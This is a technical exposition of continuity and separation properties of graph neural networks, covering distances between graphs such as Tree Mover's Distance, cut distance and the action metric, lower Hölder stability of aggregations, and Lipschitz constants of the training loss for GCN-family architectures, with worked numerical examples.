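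Chuang and Jegelka's theorem covers a GIN in which layer l applies a function with Lipschitz constant K_l to the sum over a node and its neighbours. A sum over all nodes and a last function with constant K_(L+1) give the output. Then

|f(G) − f(G′)| ≤ K₁ ⋯ K_(L+1) · TMD(G, G′),

with trees of depth L + 1. With one layer and identity functions, each node of the triangle gets the value 3, for a total of 9. The path gives 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The outputs differ by 2, exactly the TMD.

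For deeper networks the weights w come from Pascal's triangle, because a feature can reach the root by several routes. In two layers, a neighbour's feature can move to the root in the first layer and stay there, or stay in place and move to the root in the second. The theorem therefore counts it twice, and counts the root's own feature and each feature two steps away once.

With blank trees, the Lipschitz bound holds only if the layer functions map zero to zero, which functions with bias terms may not do. Without this condition, adding isolated nodes with feature zero could change the output even though the TMD between the original and enlarged graphs is 0.

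Chuang and Jegelka also bound the effect of deleting an edge. The bound grows with the number of walks that start at the edge's two endpoints, so deleting an edge at a hub can have a larger effect than deleting one at the margin. The opposite held for the GCN in a regular graph, because normalization reduces the weight of every edge as the degree grows. On MUTAG, a dataset of small molecules, they found that TMD correlated strongly with the differences in the outputs of trained GINs. An earlier distance, which compares node embeddings and so loses structure within the trees, correlated only weakly. TMD is slow to compute, taking about 0.3 seconds per pair for graphs of 30 nodes and 32 seconds per pair for graphs of 284.

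### Tree and forest distances

The tree distance, which Böker defined in 2021, also compares computation trees but without constructing them. For two graphs with n nodes and adjacency matrices A and A′, it is the minimum of

‖AS − SA′‖

over all doubly stochastic matrices S, whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. If S had to be a permutation matrix, a value of 0 would mean that the graphs are the same up to numbering. A doubly stochastic S can also match a node with fractions of several nodes. A common choice of norm is the cut norm, the largest absolute value of the sum over any block of entries that one gets by choosing some rows and some columns.

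For the triangle and the path, the entries of AS sum to 6 and those of SA′ sum to 4, because multiplying by S preserves the sum of a matrix's entries. The cut norm of the difference is therefore at least 2, and matching the nodes one to one attains this bound. For a hexagon and two separate triangles, the tree distance is 0, because setting every entry of S to 1/6 makes every entry of both products 1/3. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so message passing with equal starting features cannot distinguish them.

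*Covered Forest* (Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2024) connects these distances with TMD. Its forest distance replaces the recursion with a single matching. One collects all computation trees of each graph into a forest, adds blank nodes where branches are missing, matches the two forests while preserving parent-child relations, and sums the feature differences. With the same level weights, the minimum of this sum over all such matchings equals the TMD, so the Lipschitz bound for sum aggregation carries over.

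For the tree distance, the survey by Vasileiou and colleagues uses a weaker property, equicontinuity. This means that for every tolerance there is a distance such that, if two graphs are closer than that distance, every network in the class gives them outputs that differ by less than the tolerance. Unlike a Lipschitz or Hölder condition, equicontinuity does not specify how small that distance must be.

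The right distance also depends on the aggregation. A network that averages over neighbours gives the same output on the triangle and the path when all features are 1, although the TMD between them is positive. *Covered Forest* therefore defines another distance for mean aggregation and proves that mean-aggregation networks are Lipschitz with respect to it.

### Cut distance

TMD grows without limit as graphs grow. The distance between a graph of one isolated node with feature 1 and a graph of n such nodes is n − 1, so no finite number of balls can cover graphs of every size. Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, avoids this by scaling every graph to the same size. For a graph with n nodes, Levie divides the unit square into n × n equal cells and colours cell (i, j) black if nodes i and j share an edge. This picture is a graphon, a symmetric function W(x,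 y) with values between 0 and 1, and the node features become a function f on the interval from 0 to 1.

The cut norm of a difference W − V is the largest absolute value of its integral over any rectangle S × T, where S and T are any measurable subsets of the interval. Levie adds a similar norm for the difference in features. The cut distance is the smallest value of this sum over all rearrangements of one graph's interval. For the triangle and the path, 2 of the 9 cells differ, so the distance is 2/9. No rearrangement can lower it, because the total black areas differ by 2/9.

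The cut distance can be small even when many individual edges differ. Two random graphs on 1,000 nodes, each with edge probability 1/2, differ on about half of all pairs of nodes. But extra edges in one place offset missing ones nearby, so the cut norm of the difference is at most about 0.045.

Levie's networks divide the sum over neighbours by n, so that node x aggregates ∫W(x, y)f(y)dy. To see why the cut norm controls this step, take a feature function with values between 0 and r. Such a function is a stack of indicator functions, one for the set {f > t} at each height t between 0 and r. On each of these sets the cut norm bounds the integral of W − V, so for any set of nodes S,

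|∫_S ∫ (W − V)(x, y) f(y) dy dx| ≤ r · ‖W − V‖_cut.

Applying this layer by layer, Levie proves that networks with Lipschitz message and update functions are Lipschitz in the graph and the features together, with a constant exponential in the number of layers. His theorem holds the arrangement of both graphs fixed and omits the readout. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (Rauchwerger and Levie, 2026) extends it to the cut distance, several features per node, and networks with a readout.

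For node-level outputs, the theorem limits only the average change. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, connecting one isolated node to all the others changes the cut norm by about 0.002, but that node's aggregated value can go from 0 to almost 1.

### Mover's distance on iterated degree measures

Message passing cannot distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles, but their cut distance is positive because they contain different numbers of triangles. Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2025), in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, use a distance that avoids this mismatch. It is based on iterated degree measures, which *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* describes as a version of computation trees for graphs with infinitely many nodes.

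A node's measure at level 1 puts mass 1/n on the feature of each neighbour, so its total mass is the node's degree divided by n. At level 2 the mass lies on the neighbours' level-1 descriptions, and so on. The graph is represented by a probability distribution over these descriptions, with equal weight on every node. The distance between two nodes is the sum of the difference in their own features, the optimal transport distance between their measures, and the difference in total mass. The distance between two graphs is the optimal transport distance between their distributions of nodes.

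In the triangle, each node's level-1 measure has mass 2/3. In the path, the middle node has 2/3 and each end has 1/3. Each end therefore differs from its matched node in the triangle by 1/3, and averaging over the three nodes gives 2/9. Rauchwerger and colleagues prove that networks with normalized sums are Lipschitz in this distance and separate graphs that are far apart in it.

The table compares the four distances when every feature is 1, with depth 2 and w = 1 for TMD.

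| Pair of graphs | TMD | Tree distance (cut norm) | Cut distance | Mover's distance on degree measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle and three-node path | 2 | 2 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Single edge and four-node cycle | 8 | Requires equal sizes | 0 | 0 |
| Hexagon and two triangles | 0 | 0 | Positive | 0 |

The edge and the four-node cycle have the same graphon up to rearrangement, because the cycle is an edge with each node doubled. Each node in either graph is adjacent to half of the nodes in its graph, so a network that divides by n treats the two graphs alike. A one-layer GIN with identity functions outputs 4 on the edge and 12 on the cycle, and the difference of 8 again equals the TMD.

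### Coarse and fine distances

As the background section explained, a finite covering number requires a coarse distance between graphs, while a finite Lipschitz constant requires a fine one. Ideally, the space of graphs is also compact, meaning every infinite sequence of graphs has a subsequence that converges to a graph or to a limit object such as a graphon.

Two extreme choices of distance between graphs show the conflict between making networks Lipschitz and covering the graphs with few balls. If any two graphs that message passing can distinguish are at distance 1, every network with bounded output is Lipschitz, but covering the graphs takes infinitely many small balls because there are infinitely many distinguishable graphs. If all graphs are at distance 0 from each other, one ball covers them, but only networks with constant output are continuous.

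The cut distance satisfies both requirements for networks with normalized sums. Levie proves that the space of graphons with bounded features is compact, though covering it takes an enormous number of balls. The hexagon example shows that the cut distance is finer than necessary. The mover's distance is coarser and still gives a Lipschitz constant, so fewer balls of small radius should be needed to cover the same graphs.

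### The failure on sparse graphs

Both of these distances satisfy the two requirements only because the networks divide by n. A graph with 1,000 nodes and four neighbours per node has an edge density of 4/1,000 = 0.004. Its cut distance from the empty graph is therefore 0.004 if the features are the same, and any two such graphs are at most 0.004 apart in cut norm. For example, a ring-shaped lattice and a graph of 200 separate five-node clusters count as nearly identical to each other and to the empty graph.

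A network with normalized sums is Lipschitz here but almost useless, because each node receives only 0.004 times its neighbours' average feature. Plain summation preserves the signal, but no single Lipschitz constant holds for all graph sizes. If all features are 1, one round of summation followed by an average over nodes outputs 4 on the four-regular graph and 0 on the empty graph. With n nodes, the cut distance between these graphs is 4/n, so the ratio of output change to graph change is n. This problem affects many graphs on which people use GNNs, since most molecules, road networks and citation networks are sparse.

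### Graph operators and the action metric

*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) represents a graph by an operator A rather than by the entries of its adjacency matrix. The operator takes a function v on the nodes and returns the aggregated values Av. The matrix behind A may be the adjacency matrix or a normalized version, so the theory covers several kinds of aggregation. Unlike graphons, the limits of these operators, called graphops, can describe infinite graphs in which each node has a sparse neighbourhood.

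The action metric compares two operators on different node sets by applying them to test functions. For an operator A and k functions v₁, …, v_k with values between −1 and 1, each node gets a list containing the values of these functions, the values of Av₁, …, Av_k and the node's own features. Keeping only the distribution of these lists over the nodes removes the node numbering and the graph's size. The set of distributions from all possible choices of test functions is the graph's k-profile. The distance between two k-profiles is the largest transport distance from a distribution in either set to the nearest one in the other. The action metric is the sum of these distances over all k, weighted by 2^(−k).

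In this metric, the four-regular graph stays far from the empty graph at every size. With the test function v = 1, plain summation gives Av = 4 at every node, while the empty graph gives Av = 0 for every test function. The profiles for k = 1 are therefore at least 4 apart, and with weight 1/2 they add at least 2 to the distance.

Amran and colleagues prove that message-passing networks are Lipschitz in the action metric on the class of operators for which the total weight that any node aggregates is at most some number r. The constant depends on r, the number of layers and the Lipschitz constants of the update functions. Plain summation belongs to this class if the degrees are bounded. By the row-sum estimate in the previous section, the GCN's normalization belongs to it if the ratio of the largest to the smallest degree is bounded. In a more general class of graphops, the network's output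 is only Hölder continuous.

One aggregation step shows why the bound r matters. Closeness of distributions only guarantees that features are close on average over the nodes. Suppose that two sets of features with values between −1 and 1 differ by e on average. If every row of the symmetric matrix A sums to at most r, so does every column, and the aggregated values differ by at most r · e on average. This is a Lipschitz bound. If one knows only that A has spectral norm 1, one has to pass through the root mean square, because the spectral norm controls squares. No difference exceeds 2, so the mean square of the differences is at most 2e, and

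average change in Av ≤ root mean square change in v ≤ √(2e).

The exponent has dropped from 1 to 1/2, and large stars show that it cannot stay at 1. In a star with 10,000 leaves, raising the centre's feature from 0 to 1 changes the features by 0.0001 on average. With the GCN matrix Ã, each leaf's aggregated value rises by 1/√20,002 ≈ 0.0071, so the average output change is about 71 times the average input change. With 100 leaves the factor is about 7. This factor grows with the square root of the number of leaves, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all stars, but the square-root bound does.

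The argument fails for operators that are bounded only relative to the largest value of v, because a small average difference can still include a large difference at a few nodes. Amran and colleagues report that their continuity analysis does not work for this widest class, and they conjecture that its networks are not even uniformly equicontinuous.

The action metric also separates some graphs that message passing cannot. In a graph made of two disjoint triangles, let v be 1 on one triangle and −1 on the other. Then Av = 2v, where A is the adjacency matrix. In a hexagon, this equation holds only if v is constant, so the distance between the two graphs is positive. Yet every message-passing network gives them the same output when all nodes have the same features. Amran and colleagues therefore return to the mover's distance and extend it to the bounded class of operators. The space is also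 compact in this distance, so finitely many balls cover it, but they give no explicit bound on the number of balls. They prove that the networks are uniformly equicontinuous, without a Lipschitz constant or Hölder exponent.

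## How strongly different graphs are kept apart

### Lower Lipschitz and lower Hölder conditions

An upper Lipschitz constant does not require a network to tell any two inputs apart. A network with constant output has the lowest possible constant, 0, but learns nothing. Most theory on distinguishing graphs only asks whether a network can separate two graphs at all, without controlling how far apart their outputs remain, as Sverdlov (2026) points out in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*. A bound from below fills that gap. A function f is lower Lipschitz if some c > 0 satisfies

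|f(x) − f(y)| ≥ c · |x − y| for all x and y,

and lower Hölder with exponent α ≥ 1 if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≥ c · |x − y|^α.

For example, x² on the interval from 0 to 1 is lower Hölder with exponent 2 and c = 1. It is not lower Lipschitz because it is too flat near zero, where it maps 0 and 0.01 to values only 0.0001 apart. Its inverse, √x, is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2. In general, the inverse of a lower Hölder function with exponent α is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/α. A larger α therefore means weaker separation of nearby inputs.

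A function is bi-Lipschitz if it has a lower constant c > 0 and a finite upper constant C. Multiplying all outputs by ten multiplies both constants by ten, so the informative quantity is their ratio C/c, called the distortion.

For graphs, the lower condition requires a distance that is zero whenever message passing cannot distinguish two graphs, such as Tree Mover's Distance (TMD).

### Separation on average over random weights

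Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, analyse how well different aggregations separate multisets, which are unordered collections that may contain repeated elements. The features of a node's neighbours form a multiset. A common aggregation is

s(X) = sum of σ(a·x − b) over all x in X,

with a random direction a, a random bias b and an activation function σ. A wide network computes many such sums with different a and b.

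With ReLU, no fixed network of this form is lower Hölder for any exponent. If each node has one feature, each ReLU term has a kink at a single point. A finite network has finitely many kinks, so every term is linear near a value t that is not a kink. For small ε, the network then gives the multisets {t − ε, t + ε} and {t − 2ε, t + 2ε} identical outputs, because their elements have the same total. The lower Hölder condition is too strict, because it rules out even wide ReLU networks, which separate multisets well in numerical tests.

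Davidson and Dym therefore average over the weights. A network is lower Hölder in expectation with exponent α if some c > 0 satisfies

E[ |f(x, w) − f(y, w)|^p ] ≥ c^p · d(x, y)^(αp) for all pairs x, y,

where E is the average over random weights w. From here on p = 2, which makes the left side a mean square. The condition only requires that random weights separate each pair on average, so different weights may separate different pairs. Width makes the average meaningful for a single network. With W independent copies side by side, the mean square difference for a given pair fluctuates less, in proportion to 1/√W.

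Davidson and Dym average over weights rather than over graphs because a developer chooses the distribution of the initial weights but does not know the distribution of the data. The definition therefore describes networks before training. They conjecture that poor initial separation is hard to correct through training.

### A worked example with two multisets

The multisets {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε} show where the exponents come from. Each element is ε away from its counterpart, so the distance between the multisets is 2ε. Let a = 1.

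With ReLU, a bias b above 2ε makes every term of both sums zero. A bias below −2ε makes every term positive, so both sums equal −2b. The sums differ only if b lies between −2ε and 2ε, and then by at most ε. If b is uniform between −1 and 1, the mean square difference is 4ε³/3, and its square root is about 1.15 · ε^(3/2). The exponent therefore cannot be smaller than 3/2. Davidson and Dym prove that 3/2 also suffices for all multisets of bounded size, provided the range of the bias covers the features.

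A smooth activation such as the sigmoid has no kinks, so nearly every bias gives a nonzero but tiny difference. Both multisets sum to zero, so the first-order Taylor terms cancel and the difference is about 3ε² · σ″(−b). The exponent is therefore at least 2 here, and larger multisets can raise it. For example, {−√3, −1, 1, √3} and {−2, 0, 0, 2} have the same sum, sum of squares and sum of cubes, so if every element is multiplied by ε, the sums of their activations differ only at order ε⁴. For multisets of up to n elements, Davidson and Dym construct pairs that force the exponent to be at least n.

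Sort-based aggregation avoids the cancellation. It projects the elements onto a random direction, sorts the resulting numbers and takes the inner product of the sorted list with a random unit vector. The sorted lists (−ε, ε) and (−2ε, 2ε) differ by (−ε, ε), so the root mean square of the output difference is ε.

| Aggregation | Root mean square difference at ε = 0.01 | Lower Hölder exponent, up to n elements |
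|---|---|---|
| ReLU sum | 0.00115 | 3/2 |
| Sigmoid sum | At most 0.00003 | At least n |
| Sorting | 0.01 | 1 |

At ε = 0.01, the ReLU sums are equal for 98% of biases. A narrow ReLU network may therefore fail to separate a pair that a smooth network separates very slightly, while a wide ReLU network separates it much better.

Davidson and Dym also propose an adaptive ReLU sum, which picks the bias between the smallest and largest projected element of each multiset. This always keeps the bias in a useful range, but the exponent is still 3/2. Pairs such as {−1, 0, 0, 1} and {−1, −ε, ε, 1} rule out a better exponent, because the outer elements make the range much wider than the small window in which the bias distinguishes the two multisets.

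### Exponents grow with depth

A message-passing network with K layers aggregates K + 1 times, once per layer and once in the readout, and it can lose separation each time. Davidson and Dym construct pairs of trees, called ε-trees, in which the ±ε pattern recurs at every level. With smooth activations, the first aggregation reduces differences of order ε to order ε², the next reduces them to order ε⁴, and so on, because the first-order terms cancel at each step. With ReLU, the outputs differ only if the bias falls in a small window at each of the K + 1 steps, which has probability proportional to ε^(K+1). Even then they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε, so the root mean square difference is of order ε^(1 + (K+1)/2).

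The table gives the resulting limits on the exponent. The number in parentheses is a distance of 0.1 raised to that exponent, ignoring constants.

| Depth K | ReLU sums, at least | Smooth sums, at least | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0.01) | 4 (10⁻⁴) | 1 (0.1) |
| 2 | 2.5 (0.003) | 8 (10⁻⁸) | 1 (0.1) |
| 3 | 3 (0.001) | 16 (10⁻¹⁶) | 1 (0.1) |

Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so at depth 3 a smooth network can map two clearly different graphs to outputs that a computer stores as the same number. In single precision, where the spacing is about 10⁻⁷, this can already happen at depth 2.

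ReLU sums can behave worse than the table shows. Davidson and Dym describe two graphs that two rounds of message passing can distinguish in principle, but that a two-layer ReLU network of width 1 can't separate with any choice of weights. Separating them requires a bias near 0 for some neighbourhoods and near 1 for others, and a single bias can't be both. An earlier version of their paper wrongly claimed that a network built from lower Hölder parts is always lower Hölder. They suspect that sufficiently wide ReLU networks satisfy the condition with some exponent, but they leave the proof open.

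SortMPNN, which sorts in every aggregation, has exponent 1 at every depth, even with width 1, because a random direction usually preserves the lengths of any fixed number of difference vectors at once, up to a constant factor. The constant can still get worse with depth. In the proof, the guaranteed share of good weights falls by a factor of four at each step, to 1/256 for three layers and a readout.

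### Experiments on ε-trees and on real graphs

Davidson and Dym tested whether poor separation at the start matters after training. They trained classifiers on 100 pairs of ε-trees of height 4, with ε between 0.1 and 1. One tree in each pair was labeled 0 and the other 1. The networks had two message-passing layers and widths from 64 to 512, and trained for 10 epochs. GIN, GCN, GAT and the networks with plain ReLU or smooth sums all had an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. SortMPNN and AdaptMPNN, which uses adaptive ReLU sums, reached 1.0.

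The exponents can't fully explain why the plain networks failed. They failed even at ε = 1, where ε^α equals 1 for every α, so small constants or the short training probably contributed. AdaptMPNN also separated these trees without a proven exponent of 1. Its worst case is expected to resemble that of ReLU sums, but the ε-trees do not trigger it.

On ordinary data the differences are much smaller. The first three rows below give percent accuracy on small graph-classification datasets. Peptides-func is a multi-label task scored by average precision, and peptides-struct is a regression task scored by error, so lower is better.

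| Dataset | GIN | GCN | SortMPNN | AdaptMPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 85.6 ± 5.8 | 91.0 ± 6.2 | 90.4 ± 6.1 |
| Proteins | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 76.5 ± 3.7 | 75.1 ± 3.6 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 ± 1.7 | 80.2 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.8 | 82.8 ± 1.7 |
| Peptides-func | 0.662 (with edge features) | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.693 |
| Peptides-struct | 0.2473 (with edge features) | 0.2460 | 0.2464 | 0.2484 |

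SortMPNN's lead over GIN on the first three datasets is well within one standard deviation. These scores are also optimistic, because Davidson and Dym report the best of 30 random configurations at its best epoch on the validation data, while the baseline figures come from earlier papers. On ZINC12K, a molecular regression benchmark, they replaced GIN with SortMPNN inside a more powerful architecture, which lowered the error in five of eight variants. The clearest advantage on real data appeared on peptides-struct, when they shrank the models from 500,000 parameters to as few as 1,000. SortMPNN and AdaptMPNN then outperformed the GCN, as one would expect if sorting needs less width to keep graphs apart.

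### Bi-Lipschitz networks

SortMPNN needs the largest neighbourhood size in advance, because it pads every multiset to the same length. *FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. Its network projects the neighbours' features onto a direction and sorts them, then treats the sorted values as a step function on the interval from 0 to 1. A cosine transform of this function at a chosen frequency gives one output coordinate. The last coordinate records the number of neighbours, since the step function alone would not distinguish {1, 2} from {1, 1, 2, 2}.

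Sverdlov and colleagues prove that FSW-GNN is bi-Lipschitz for almost every fixed choice of weights, rather than only on average, on graphs with at most N nodes and bounded features. The theorem holds for TMD if no feature vector is zero, and for a version of the tree distance extended to node features and graphs of different sizes. The proof uses the fact that two nonnegative piecewise-linear functions on a bounded polygon are within constant factors of each other if they are zero at the same points. For any two graph structures, the output difference and the graph distance (with suitable norms) are both piecewise linear in the features, and there are finitely many structures with at most N nodes.

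The same fact explains why sums fail. A ReLU sum is piecewise linear, but it gives some different multisets the same output. A smooth sum can avoid such collisions, but because it is curved, the difference between its outputs can shrink faster than the distance between the multisets, as x² shrinks faster than x near zero.

The theorem gives no value for c or C. It also assumes N layers and a width of at least 2Nd + 2 for d features per node. For a graph of Cora's size, that width would be about 7.8 million. Sverdlov and colleagues expect much smaller widths to suffice in practice, but cannot rule out that the distortion grows with depth.

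Tests of FSW-GNN on long-range message passing suggest that it separates graphs well at moderate depths but less well at greater ones. In one task, the network has to carry a feature from a source node to a target r steps away. FSW-GNN was the only network with 100% accuracy on all three graph shapes up to r = 15, but its performance deteriorated beyond r = 20. In node classification, it reached 81.6% accuracy on Wisconsin, a graph of 251 nodes, compared with 45.9% for the GCN. On Cora, the two were nearly equal, at 86.4% and 85.8%.

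Being bi-Lipschitz does not explain all such differences. Sverdlov and colleagues state that their proof also applies to SortMPNN, yet on the Squirrel dataset SortMPNN reached 74.7% accuracy and FSW-GNN 36.4%.

*Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) turns sets of points in space, such as atoms with known positions, into complete graphs with the pairwise distances as edge weights. Standard message passing on these graphs is upper Lipschitz in one of the distances the paper studies. A lower bound is possible only in the plane, because in higher dimensions message passing gives some genuinely different point sets the same output.

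### From separation to generalization

Poor separation can weaken a generalization bound through the final classifier. Suppose that the closest graphs from two classes are δ apart and that the message-passing layers give them embeddings only cδ^α apart. If the classifier's scores for the two graphs have to differ by a margin γ, its slope must be at least

γ / (cδ^α).

If the message-passing layers have upper constant C, the product bound for the whole network is then at least Cγ/(cδ^α). A function acting directly on the graphs could achieve the same margin with slope γ/δ, so the bound is larger by a factor of (C/c) · δ^(1−α). With δ = 0.1 and c = C = γ = 1, the required slope is 10 for α = 1, 1,000 for α = 3 and 10¹⁶ for α = 16. Lowering C by scaling down the embeddings does not help, because c falls by the same factor and the classifier must become steeper.

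This argument rests on bounds. The experiments above don't test it directly, since they report accuracy or prediction error rather than the generalization gap. The product can also overstate the sensitivity of the whole network, because a steep classifier may only undo the shrinking in earlier layers. However, the classifier still amplifies any error introduced between those layers and the classifier. With a slope of 1,000, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ in the embedding can change the score by 10⁻⁴.

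The argument concerns only pairs of graphs with different labels, while a lower Lipschitz condition applies to all pairs. If a molecule's label depends only on whether it contains a certain chemical group, a network that ignores the rest of the molecule has c = 0 and classifies perfectly. In *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024) likewise find that the ability to distinguish more graphs is by itself a poor guide to generalization, and they use the margin between classes to identify when that ability helps.

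Negishi, Gärtner and Welke (2025), in *WILTing Trees*, tested this distinction with 48 message-passing networks per dataset. Training did not consistently bring the distances between embeddings closer to structural graph distances such as TMD, and closer agreement was not associated with better performance. They then measured how much more similar a graph's label was to those of its nearest neighbours among the embeddings than to those of the remaining graphs. Training consistently increased this difference, and its rank correlation with test accuracy was about 0.7 on Mutagenicity, a molecular dataset, and about 0.5 on ENZYMES.

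Preserving all distances should matter more when the task is to predict a distance. Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Towards Metric-Faithful Neural Graph Matching*, study networks that estimate graph edit distance, the smallest number of node and edge changes that turns one graph into another. On a fixed dataset, let a and b be the smallest and largest values of edit distance divided by tree distance. They prove that if the edit distance of one pair of graphs exceeds that of another pair by more than a factor of (b/a) · (C/c), the distances between embeddings rank the two pairs correctly. With b/a = 3, reducing the distortion C/c from 4 to 2 lowers this factor from 12 to 6.

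Replacing the message-passing layers of eight existing models with FSW-GNN layers improved both the average error and the ranking in all 32 comparisons, with each version run ten times on four datasets. The improvement varied widely. The error of GraSP on a dataset of social networks fell from 1.205 to 0.114, while that of GraphEDX on a molecular dataset fell only from 0.572 to 0.537. The replacement changes more than the lower constant, so these results alone don't isolate the effect of that constant. However, even before training, the new layers reduced the error of GraSP's embedding distances by between 26% and 91% on six datasets, so at least part of the advantage comes from the architecture itself.

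## How the training loss responds to changes in the weights

The constants in the previous sections describe how a network with given weights responds to different inputs. In training, the graph and the features stay fixed while each optimization step moves the weights. Tang and Liu bound the effect of such moves with two numbers for each architecture. Let ℓ(w; z) be the loss on node z, where w is the vector of all weights. Then

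|ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w′; z)| ≤ L · ‖w − w′‖

‖∇ℓ(w; z) − ∇ℓ(w′; z)‖ ≤ P · max(‖w − w′‖^α, ‖w − w′‖)

for every node z and all w and w′ within a distance r of the initial weights. They call L the Lipschitz continuity constant and P the Hölder smoothness constant. Both are constants in the weights. L limits the change in the loss, and P limits the change in its gradient with respect to the weights.

L depends on the features only through c_X, an upper bound on the length of every feature vector, and on the graph only through norms of matrices built from Ã. If all features become ten times larger, so does L, while the network's constant with respect to the features stays the same. L also depends on c_W, an upper bound on the spectral norm of every weight matrix. If the initial matrices have norm at most s and training can move each one by at most r, then c_W is at most s + r, so L grows with r.

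### Deriving L for a two-layer GCN

A two-layer GCN computes a score for each class at each node, as the rows of

Ã σ(ÃXW₁) W₂.

Softmax turns a node's scores into probabilities ŷ. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The derivation traces how a change in the weights affects the loss.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is ŷ − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its length is at most √2, so the loss changes by at most √2 times the change in the scores.
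2. After the first aggregation, node i holds the sum of Ã_ij·x_j over all nodes j, which has length at most c_X·‖Ã‖∞. W₁ multiplies this length by at most c_W, the activation doesn't increase it, and the second aggregation contributes another factor ‖Ã‖∞. The vector that W₂ multiplies therefore has length at most c_X·c_W·‖Ã‖∞².
3. Changing W₂ to W₂′ changes the scores by at most that length times ‖W₂ − W₂′‖.
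4. Changing W₁ to W₁′ changes the hidden vectors by at most c_X·‖Ã‖∞·‖W₁ − W₁′‖. The second aggregation multiplies this by at most ‖Ã‖∞ and W₂ by at most c_W, so the factor is again c_X·c_W·‖Ã‖∞².
5. If both matrices change, the two effects add up. The sum of the lengths of the two changes is at most √2 times the length of the combined change w − w′.

The factors √2 from steps 1 and 5 multiply to 2, which gives

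L_GCN = 2 · c_X · c_W · ‖Ã‖∞².

On the star with four leaves, ‖Ã‖∞ is 1.465, so L_GCN is 2.146 in units of 2·c_X·c_W.

The √2 from step 1 is a Lipschitz constant, and some papers call it L. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) takes the value √2 from Tang and Liu, but its L describes how the loss responds to the network's output. That L does not depend on the features, weights or graph, and has the same value for every architecture with this loss. *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) likewise defines the loss as Lipschitz continuous with respect to its argument, and explicitly not with respect to the weights.

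### SGC, APPNP, GPR-GNN and GCNII

The simplified graph convolution (SGC) is a GCN without activation functions. Its two aggregations combine into one multiplication by Ã², so the scores are Ã²XW₁W₂, and the same steps give

L_SGC = 2 · c_X · c_W · ‖Ã²‖∞.

APPNP applies an ordinary two-layer network to each node separately and then spreads the results over the graph. In each of K rounds, a node keeps a share γ of its starting value and takes the rest from an aggregation with Ã. Together the rounds amount to multiplying by

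g(Ã) = γI + γ(1−γ)Ã + … + γ(1−γ)^(K−1)Ã^(K−1) + (1−γ)^K Ã^K,

so L_APPNP = 2·c_X·c_W·‖g(Ã)‖∞. With γ = 0.1 and K = 2, the filter is 0.1·I + 0.09·Ã + 0.81·Ã². On the star, the largest row sum is 0.1 + 0.09 × 1.465 + 0.81 × 1.325 ≈ 1.305.

GPR-GNN has the same structure, but training also chooses the coefficients γ₀, …, γ_K of the powers of Ã. These coefficients are then part of w, and L needs a term for them:

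L_GPR = √(L_W² + L_γ²), with

L_W = 2 · c_X · c_W · ‖g(Ã)‖∞

L_γ = √2 · c_X · c_W² · (‖Ã⁰‖∞ + ‖Ã¹‖∞ + … + ‖Ã^K‖∞).

L_γ contains c_W twice because the coefficients multiply vectors that have already passed through both weight matrices. GPR-GNN therefore has a larger constant than APPNP with the same coefficients. Its coefficients can also be large or negative. For example, the filter I − Ã, which subtracts the aggregated value from a node's own, has infinity norm 2.065 on the star, compared with 1.305 for the APPNP filter. Tang and Liu therefore recommend regularizing the coefficients.

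GCNII is a GCN designed to remain accurate with many layers. It first computes H₀ = σ(XW₀), and each layer then mixes a share a of H₀ back in and replaces part of its weight matrix by the identity:

H_l = σ( ((1−a)ÃH_(l−1) + aH₀) · ((1−b)I + bW_l) ).

A last matrix W₃ turns H₂ into scores. Tang and Liu allow different shares in each layer. With equal shares, the constant follows from C = 1 − b + b·c_W and the bounds B₁ and B₂ on the lengths of the node vectors after each layer:

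B₁ = C · c_X · c_W · ((1−a)‖Ã‖∞ + a)

B₂ = C · ((1−a)‖Ã‖∞ · B₁ + a · c_X · c_W)

L_GCNII² = 4B₂² + 2(b·c_W·B₂/C)² + 2((1−a)·b·c_W·‖Ã‖∞·B₁)².

The term 4B₂² comes from W₀ and W₃, and the other two come from W₂ and W₁.

| Architecture | L | On the star, in units of 2·c_X·c_W |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2·c_X·c_W·‖Ã‖∞² | 2.146 |
| SGC | 2·c_X·c_W·‖Ã²‖∞ | 1.325 |
| APPNP, γ = 0.1, K = 2 | 2·c_X·c_W·‖g(Ã)‖∞ | 1.305 |
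| GPR-GNN, same coefficients | √(L_W² + L_γ²) | 2.98 if c_W = 1, 1.87 if c_W = 0.5 |
| GCNII, a = 0.1, b = 0 | 2·B₂ | 1.970 |
| GCNII, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | Full formula above | 2.19 if c_W = 1 |

With a = b = 0, GCNII has the same constant as the GCN, so Tang and Liu are correct that its constant is no higher than the GCN's for the best choice of a and b. If c_W is at least 1, the constant is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0, where it equals 1 in the units of the table, but GCNII then ignores the graph and is not a useful network. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, its constant is slightly above the GCN's.

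### Growth with depth

For a GCN with K layers, the same derivation gives

√(2K) · c_X · c_W^(K−1) · ‖Ã‖∞^K.

On the star, ten layers contribute a factor of 1.465¹⁰ ≈ 45.5, even if c_W = 1. The corresponding factor for an SGC with ten aggregations is ‖Ã¹⁰‖∞ ≈ 1.36.

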